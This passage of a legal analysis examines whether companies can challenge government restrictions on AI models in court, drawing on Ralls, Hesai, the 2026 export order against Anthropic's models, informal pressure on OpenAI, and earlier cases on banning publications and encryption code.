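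Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order* that the companies appealed within days. If the May ruling stands, CFIUS may be able to satisfy *Ralls* with a detailed letter instead of the thousands of pages it produced in 2014. A letter can show a company what it must answer, but the officials who write it choose which parts of the evidence to describe, so the company may never see a document that helps its case.

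### From terrorist groups to a sensor maker

The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, has gone further than the D.C. Circuit on secret evidence. *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over suspected links to terrorism. The Treasury told the charity only one of its three reasons, seven months after freezing the assets. The Ninth Circuit held that this notice was inadequate and that the Treasury should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence.

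The charity still lost on this point because the court found the error harmless. The judges had read the record, including the classified part, and were confident that better procedure would not have changed the Treasury's decision.

The D.C. Circuit took a stricter view of harmless error on August 18, 2026, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. In January 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai on its public list of "Chinese military companies," and Hesai sued. That October, after receiving new information, the department withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional reasons. It did not show Hesai the unclassified evidence beforehand.

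The trial judge ruled for the government in July 2025. According to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025), he found that Hesai had not shown harm from the lack of notice, because it had already sent the department two letters disputing the main allegations. A unanimous panel reversed that decision in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026).

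Unlike Ralls, Hesai had not lost any companies or contracts. It argued that the listing had deprived it of liberty under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which can apply when a company suffers harm to its reputation together with a change in its legal status. The doctrine dates to a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. The notices shamed her and took away her right to buy alcohol. Hesai's listing similarly damaged its reputation and barred it from certain government contracts, grants and loans. Garcia held that Hesai did not need to identify a contract it had hoped to win, because it had lost the right to compete for one.

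Companies can also use the doctrine by showing that the stigma broadly prevents them from doing business, but this is harder. The drone maker DJI relied only on that argument for its due process claim, which it lost four days before Hesai won. DJI won on a separate claim that its listing was arbitrary and capricious, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation website explains.

The Defense Department argued that advance notice would let companies hide their foreign ties, for example by moving assets into new entities. Garcia accepted that a real risk of this kind could justify acting before giving notice. He compared this to a case in which the government had seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. But the department had to make a "particularized" showing of that risk, and it had not explained how Hesai would evade a listing that had already applied to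 it for months.

In deciding whether the error was harmless, Garcia declined to require Hesai to say what evidence it would have submitted. He quoted an earlier ruling that a complete failure to follow required procedure cannot be harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The October decision rested partly on new evidence, which Hesai could not have answered in its letters that spring. The court told the department to give Hesai a chance to respond but left the listing in force in the meantime. It did not decide Hesai's argument that the evidence was too weak.

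### Is the right worth having?

Officials who lose a case like *Ralls* can hand over the documents, read the company's reply and make the same decision again. Ralls read 3,487 pages and still had to sell its wind farms. The Defense Department put Hesai on a new list in June 2026, two months before Hesai won its appeal over the old one. After the Ralls settlement, Lawrence Ward of the law firm Dorsey & Whitney told Welitzkin that nothing had "legally" changed in the CFIUS process. A hearing may not help the company much if officials have already decided, and in a CFIUS case no judge can review how seriously the president took the company's answer.

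The main argument for disclosure is that it exposes mistakes. Agencies sometimes confuse two companies with similar names, rely on an old ownership chart or misread a technical document, and the company is often the only party that would notice. Nobody can tell which files contain such mistakes until someone outside the agency has read them. This is why the D.C. Circuit does not require a company to prove in advance that its response would have changed the decision.

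Some evidence suggests that the right changes what officials do. The State Department removed the People's Mojahedin from its terrorist list in 2012, two years after the group won its case, although the group had also lobbied hard. *Ralls* seems to have had a clearer effect on procedure. Before the 2014 disclosures, CFIUS had never had to share its evidence with investors, according to Mondaq. In the Jupiter case, CFIUS described its evidence to the companies during the investigation, without a court order. Both reviews still ended in an order to sell, so it is harder to show that better procedure has changed decisions.

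The right to see the unclassified evidence is probably most useful to a company that can also challenge the decision itself. If Ralls had found a serious mistake in the documents, it could have told CFIUS and the press, but the president could have ignored it. A company suing under the APA could show the same mistake to a judge, who could set the decision aside.

### What would carry over to an AI developer

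The Commerce Department's ban on foreign users of Heron Labs' model rests partly on a report of government hacking tests. If the report is unclassified and Heron has a protected interest at stake, *Ralls* supports Heron's right to read it before the ban becomes final. Heron's engineers might notice that the testers used a version without the safeguards customers receive. A judge would be unlikely to spot this alone, and the department might not have known it mattered.

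It makes no difference that Heron is American, because Ralls was also an American company and the court's due process reasoning did not depend on its owners being Chinese. A foreign developer may have a weaker claim, since one with no property or presence in the United States may have no due process rights.

Heron would still need to show that it had lost liberty or property. Its existing contracts with foreign customers should count, since Henderson treated valid contracts as property. Sales that Heron only hopes to make probably would not count. An export license that officials can revoke at any time might not count either, because it resembles the license in *Dames & Moore*. If the government publicly called Heron a security risk and barred it from federal contracts, *Hesai* would support a claim even if Heron had never sold the government anything.

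The form of the restriction also matters. Due process entitles a company to a hearing when officials make a decision about it in particular, but the Supreme Court has held since 1915 that people affected by a general rule do not each have a right to be heard. If the department restricted every model above a certain score on a hacking test, *Ralls* would be of little use to Heron, even if Heron's model were the only one above that score.

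The government could also argue that it had to act before giving notice, because a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be sent abroad quickly. If officials had evidence that Heron was about to send its weights to a foreign buyer, a court might well let them act first and hear Heron afterwards. The argument would be much weaker if Heron had been offering the model to the public for months, or if the government had been threatening to restrict it for weeks.

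Classified evidence is likely to be Heron's greatest obstacle. If intelligence officers ran the hacking tests, the department might classify the whole report, and *Ralls* would not entitle Heron to see any of it. A court in California would have to follow *Al Haramain* and could ask whether a summary or a lawyer with a security clearance would reduce the unfairness. For a capability claim, a summary of how the testers set up the model might be all Heron's engineers needed. A summary would help less with a claim about foreign spies, since the government might have to withhold the details Heron would want to check.

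In *Ralls*, the CFIUS statute barred the court from reviewing the president's findings, so Ralls could not ask a judge whether the evidence supported them. That bar would not apply to an export ban on Heron. Unless the export laws contained a similar bar, Heron could ask a judge whether the evidence supported the ban.

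## Can a company challenge a restriction on an AI model in court at all?

A company can usually get a judge to hear a claim that a restriction on its AI model is unconstitutional. Whether it can also argue that officials misread a statute or had too little evidence depends largely on which legal power they used. Congress has exempted export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Heron Labs could not simply ask a judge whether the evidence supported the Commerce Department's ban. If officials had merely asked Heron to hold its model back, the company might have had no decision to challenge.

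### What happened in June 2026

The Trump administration's framework for reviewing frontier models was still secret in October 2026, so it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The framework comes from *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. On June 2, President Trump told officials to design a way for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing.

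That assurance is of little use in court. It covers only one section of the order, and elsewhere Trump preserved the powers agencies already had under other laws. He also included a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those other powers against Anthropic. Officials had learned, reportedly from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of June 12, Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models.

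Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these notices to tell a company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for certain exports. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions earlier letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Such letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

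Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

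The stated danger was that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Lutnick did not explain why he thought this likely. In public, the administration spoke more about the jailbreak and Anthropic's behavior. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the unlocked model to a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

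Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's claim about access therefore depended on a disputed claim about the model's capabilities.

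On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. No judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful, because Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

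### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Legion had a serious argument that letting people abroad use Fable 5 over the internet was not an export. When someone in Toronto sends the model a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

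Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases anything, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government might reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though programmers can work backwards from one to something like its source code.

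A better argument for the government is that some of a model's answers are technology. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover working instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about contract law.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate D.C. Circuit case but found the legal basis for the export order plausible on its face. He thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

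A company could also have objected to the procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

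### Why a good legal argument may not be enough

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Commerce Department's functions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its rules on public comment and judicial review. If the APA applied, a judge would have to decide independently what counts as an export, as *Loper Bright* requires. Congress had put a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Such exemptions are understandable because an item that leaves the country during a lawsuit may be impossible to recover, and an agency that explains itself in open court may reveal what American spies know about a buyer.

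Legion invoked the APA anyway, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It could have argued that an order ECRA does not authorize is not a function under ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from the APA does not apply. But almost every company that sues thinks the order against it is unlawful, so the exemption would rarely apply if courts accepted this argument.

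A company in this position can still ask for ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review, in which the judge decides only whether an official plainly exceeded the powers granted by law. The classic example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote, and the Supreme Court held that a court could set its decision aside.

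The D.C. Circuit applied this kind of review to export controls in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to it, over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a company bringing an ultra vires claim must show three things:

- any bar on judicial review is implied, not express;
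- the company has no other way to get its statutory claim reviewed; and
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory."

The Export Control Reform Act expressly bars review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it seems to leave room for an ultra vires claim, which argues that an agency exceeded its statutory authority. Such a claim requires the agency to have violated a clear statutory prohibition, and Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo was decided on that requirement. The company argued that Congress had authorized the Entity List for certain security threats and not for human rights abuses. Judge Katsas found no clear prohibition on using it for both, and the company failed to get a preliminary injunction.

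The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local landowner wanted to overturn a license to store spent nuclear fuel, but they could not use the normal route to court because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. The Court refused to let them bring an ultra vires claim instead. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football, wrote that they require more than an agency arguably getting the law wrong. They are also unavailable when Congress has provided an adequate way to seek review or has ruled out every other form of review.

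These claims rarely win because Congress usually grants powers broadly and seldom specifies what an agency must not do. In Legion's case, ECRA does not specifically forbid treating remote access as an export. The advisory opinions were BIS's own views, and an agency does not necessarily violate a statute by changing its mind. The provision on emerging technologies even lists notifying a person of a license requirement as an example of an interim control. The complaint about the missing public process might have been stronger if a judge had read that process as a clear precondition for any interim control.

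Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that courts would reject the government's defense. It noted that some commentators had predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which had not happened. Export controls add another reason for caution, because a judge could think Legion's reading of the law was better and still rule against the company.

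The company can also apply for a license, or appeal within the Commerce Department. An appeal leaves the restriction in force unless the department agrees to suspend it. In principle a company could ignore the order and challenge it as a defendant, but each willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

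### How the choice of power changes the case

Officials who want to restrict a model can often choose between several laws, and the choice affects where a company can sue, what the judge can consider and what evidence the judge sees.

| Power | Where the company sues | What the judge can consider | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (ECRA) | Federal trial court | Constitutional claims and ultra vires claims, but not APA claims | What the parties submit; no APA record |
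| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | Usually a federal trial court | Constitutional claims, limits in the statute, and APA claims against an agency | Administrative record; the judge can read classified parts privately |
| Defense Production Act | Federal trial court | Constitutional claims and probably APA claims against an agency | Administrative record |
| Supply chain exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | Whether the exclusion was arbitrary, unsupported, unauthorized or unconstitutional | Administrative record; the judges can read classified parts privately |
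| Supply chain exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal trial court, subject to a partial bar | Constitutional and APA claims | Administrative record |
| Direct presidential order | Federal trial court, usually in a suit against the officials who carry it out | Constitutional claims and ultra vires claims | What the parties submit; no APA record |

IEEPA does not exempt agencies from the APA. Its Berman Amendment, which could matter a great deal for AI, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds, though Congress excluded some exports controlled for security reasons from this protection. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials, but Lutnick used ECRA, which has no such exception. The export regulations exclude some widely available software, but a later regulation could narrow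 that exclusion, whereas only Congress can change the Berman Amendment.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to forcing a company to supply a model than to stopping it from releasing one. It lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts and give them priority. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The act exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a company that received such an order from an agency could probably argue that the order was arbitrary.

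Hegseth instead chose supply chain exclusion under two statutes. On March 4, Anthropic received one letter under section 4713 of title 41 and another under section 3252 of title 10, which applies only to the Pentagon. Section 4713 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit and, as that court noted, bars any other judicial review. Section 3252 has no equivalent provision, but it lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons. When the Pentagon does so, the statute bars review in a bid protest, which is a challenge to how an agency awards its contracts. The wording leaves room to argue about whether that bar affects other lawsuits.

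Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, on opposite sides of the country, about largely the same conduct. It won in California in August, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported, and lost in Washington, D.C., in September. An agency that can invoke overlapping statutes gets two chances to defend a restriction, and a company that wins under only one statute may remain excluded under the other.

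A company cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to challenge an order that comes directly from the president. That rule comes from *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a case Massachusetts brought after it lost a seat in Congress because of how the government counted military personnel overseas in the 1990 census. The Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a president's decisions for abuse of discretion unless Congress expressly says they can.

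Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that officials had broken Congress's procedures for choosing which bases to close, so the president had exceeded his authority by approving the list. The Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review how he uses discretion a statute gives him. *Youngstown* was different because Truman had not claimed that any statute let him seize the steel mills.

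### Constitutional claims that survive

The exemption in ECRA covers only the APA. Under *Webster* and *Ralls*, a court would need much clearer wording before it refused to hear a constitutional claim. This gives plaintiffs an incentive to present statutory disputes as constitutional ones, but *Dalton* limits how far this works. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit relied on *Dalton* to reject a suit by foreign aid groups over money the president had declined to spend. The court reasoned that their separation-of-powers claim was really a claim that he had violated statutes.

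Due process and free speech claims avoid this problem because they rest on rights that exist whatever the statute allows. Anthropic could have argued that 90 minutes' notice and a letter without evidence were inadequate. The government would presumably have replied that the jailbreak required quick action. But before sending the letter, it had offered Anthropic the chance to fix the problem, so it arguably also had time to share what it knew. Even if Anthropic had won, though, the ruling might have changed only the procedure, as in *Ralls*.

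A retaliation claim could have gone further because it concerns the officials' motives. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for what it says, even by using a power they otherwise have. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But a department other than the Pentagon issued it, after a report from a company that was also one of Anthropic's investors. The government could also have won by showing that it would have acted the same way without a grudge. Legion would have found it hard to bring the claim because the speech at issue was Anthropic's.

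It is less clear whether restricting a model also restricts speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of model weights uncertain but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

### When the government only asks

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, instead of the general release it had planned. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The Center for American Progress, citing Axios, says the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

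The Center argues that OpenAI could hardly have seen the request as an ordinary one two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and the best route to wider availability. Both accounts may be true, because a company can sincerely prefer cooperating with officials to fighting them and still know that they could impose a worse restriction if it refused.

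OpenAI would have had trouble challenging the request. The APA generally allows review only of final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A request that a company can lawfully refuse usually fails the second requirement, even if refusing would be unwise.

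A restriction may also end before a court can rule on it. Federal courts cannot decide a moot case, one in which a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the limited release of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks, while a lawsuit usually takes months. But the government cannot always end a case by lifting a restriction. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the officials had not shown that they would not list him again for similar conduct.

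Legion could have cited *Fikre* if it had continued its suit, because Lutnick had reserved the right in his June 26 letter to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. The government might have answered that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had dealt with a particular problem, so there was no reason to expect the controls to return.

Companies also have business reasons not to sue. A developer that releases several models a year may need the goodwill of the same officials each time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Anthropic was in daily talks with the government during the export dispute. The company publicly called the order a misunderstanding. It was willing to sue the Pentagon in March, but only after negotiations broke down.

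The framework's secrecy makes these problems worse, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot easily argue that officials broke them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). That suit could make the rules public, but it cannot establish whether they are lawful.

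Courts can review informal pressure when officials use it to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and had police officers follow up. The commission argued that it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. The Court noted that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats."

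In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who oversaw insurance in New York, told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials cannot coerce private parties "to punish or suppress views that the government disfavors." To identify coercion, courts look at the whole exchange, including the official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company understood it as a threat.

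In both cases the people whose speech was at stake sued, while the businesses under pressure did not. This could help challenges to AI restrictions, since a developer's customers may be more willing to sue than the developer. The customers would still have to trace their loss to the government's actions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a suit over officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them harm.

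*Vullo* would help a developer most if officials told it to change its model's answers about politics and hinted that export controls would follow if it refused. It would help much less against a request to delay a model's release while experts tested its ability to break into computers, because the request does not target anyone's views. The developer could try to show that security was a pretext, for example with evidence that officials had let a rival friendlier to them release an equally capable model without delay.

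## How have courts judged claims that knowledge or software is too dangerous to release?

Courts have seldom checked whether a publication or a piece of software was as dangerous as the government said. In the six main cases, decided between 1971 and 2017, judges usually ruled on other questions, such as who had to prove the danger or how much discretion officials had. The exception was a case about the hydrogen bomb, in which the judge studied the technical evidence and banned a magazine article, but newspapers printed the information before the end of the year.

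These cases are the closest precedents for a claim that an AI model's capabilities make it too dangerous to release, because the government objected to what people could do with the information, no matter who had produced it.

### Banning publication in advance

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of how the United States made decisions about Vietnam. The government asked for a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the ban.

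Two of the six justices who ruled against the government believed much of what it said about the danger. Byron White was confident that disclosure would do substantial damage, and Potter Stewart thought officials were right about some of the documents. But Stewart could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. White added that Congress had not authorized a ban on publication and that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers. Both justices deferred to the government on much of the factual dispute but still ruled against it because they required near certainty of harm.

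Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, would have asked only whether the subject fell within the president's foreign relations power and whether the department head had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm. A judge who applied Harlan's approach to an AI restriction would check whether the department head had considered the danger, but not whether the harm was likely to occur.

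The government did better eight years later. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, so the government sued.

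The secretary of state said that publication would "irreparably impair the national security of the United States," and the secretary of defense said it would substantially increase the risk that more countries would get the bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in the article. Morland and the magazine said that any diligent researcher could find them.

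In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin read the competing statements and found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner.

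Warren then reasoned that wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that the error could be corrected later. Allowing publication, if that was the mistake, might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Because of this "disparity of risk," he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts.

This reasoning is appealing when the harm is irreversible, but officials could use it to justify banning almost anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. The same problem arises with AI. Warren limited the reasoning by first finding that the article contained something new and by leaving the magazine free to publish the rest. But his findings are hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, because he wrote that the article "could" speed up another country's program, yet concluded that the damage would be direct and immediate.

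Warren also turned down a suggestion to appoint independent experts, because he thought they would only add more opinions. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a selection of statements from the case, quotes scientists who thought such a panel might well side with the magazine about what competent researchers could work out from public documents. Warren did offer the parties a mediation panel that would have included two weapons scientists, but the mediation did not go ahead.

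The injunction made it harder for the magazine to argue its case in public. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a talk broadcast by MPR (1979) that a Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter to search public libraries, but that the court order forbade Knoll to confirm or deny what others had published. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up the case after other newspapers published the secret information, and the article appeared in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right.

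### Requiring a license to publish code

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the State Department controlled its export under the same law as tanks and body armor. Officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use the software to hide their communications from American intelligence.

Under these controls, the State Department told Philip Karn, a programmer, in 1994 that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption programs printed in it. When he then asked about a diskette containing the same programs, the department classified it as a "defense article."

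Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey dismissed his Administrative Procedure Act claim because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what counted as a defense article. On the First Amendment claim, Richey assumed that the programs were speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was concerned with what the diskette could do, not with any ideas it expressed.

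Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the programs from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy disguised as a factual dispute. Even if the dispute were factual, he wrote, it was "not one into which this Court can or will delve." He therefore accepted the government's claim of danger without testing it.

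The appeals court returned Karn's case to Judge Richey in 1997, after President Clinton had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. Those controls then rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not exempt agencies from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In a brief filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government noted that the appeals court had neither reversed nor vacated Richey's decision, but argued that Karn's APA claim was still unreviewable.

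Daniel Bernstein had more success with a different argument. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He had written it partly to mock the rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. A hash function reduces data to a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to turn one into an encryption system.

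In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression when cryptographers used it to share ideas. The export licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, and it lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The president had no deadline for deciding applications referred to him, and courts could not review refusals.

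Fletcher did not have to decide how dangerous encryption was, because the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for controlling computers. He wrote that most people who exported encryption source code wanted to keep messages secret, not to discuss cryptography.

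The Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew the opinion in September, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before that panel met, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein's own account on cr.yp.to says that the government backed away from its remaining rules at a hearing in 2002, and that the judge then dismissed the case as unripe, meaning too early to decide. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on discourse.net, accused the government of a "strategic amelioration of rules whenever they looked about to be struck down."

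Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it can also run a computer. Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote that national security could outweigh this protection, but the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The evidence did not settle the question, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new, looser export rules. Martin's opinion is still precedent, unlike Fletcher's.

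A similar dispute arose over 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a nonprofit in Texas, had posted files that let people make a plastic pistol at home. In 2013 the State Department asked it to take the files down, saying that posting them online exported weapons data to foreigners. The group complied, then sued and asked the court to suspend the licensing requirement during the case.

In *Def. Distributed v. United States Dep't of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal to grant Defense Distributed a preliminary injunction. The judges reasoned that national security "might be permanently harmed" if they granted the injunction, while the group's rights "might be temporarily harmed" if they did not, in a passage quoted by Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. That headline is misleading, because the judges declined to consider whether the group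 was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

This resembles Warren's disparity of risk, except that Warren examined the evidence. In 2017, the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. Judge Jennifer Elrod objected that the panel had accepted a "mere assertion" of danger, and pointed out that the "temporary" harm had already lasted more than three years. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish its files, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked their release.

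In the Pentagon Papers case, the government carried the burden of proof because it had to ask a court to stop the newspapers from publishing. In the gun case, however, Defense Distributed had to ask a court to lift a restriction that was already in place. If the Commerce Department requires Heron Labs to get a license before foreigners can use its model, Heron will also have to ask for an injunction, and any doubt about the danger may count against it. A developer in this position would do well to argue, as Bernstein did, that the licensing system itself is a prior restraint.

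### Is the information already available elsewhere?

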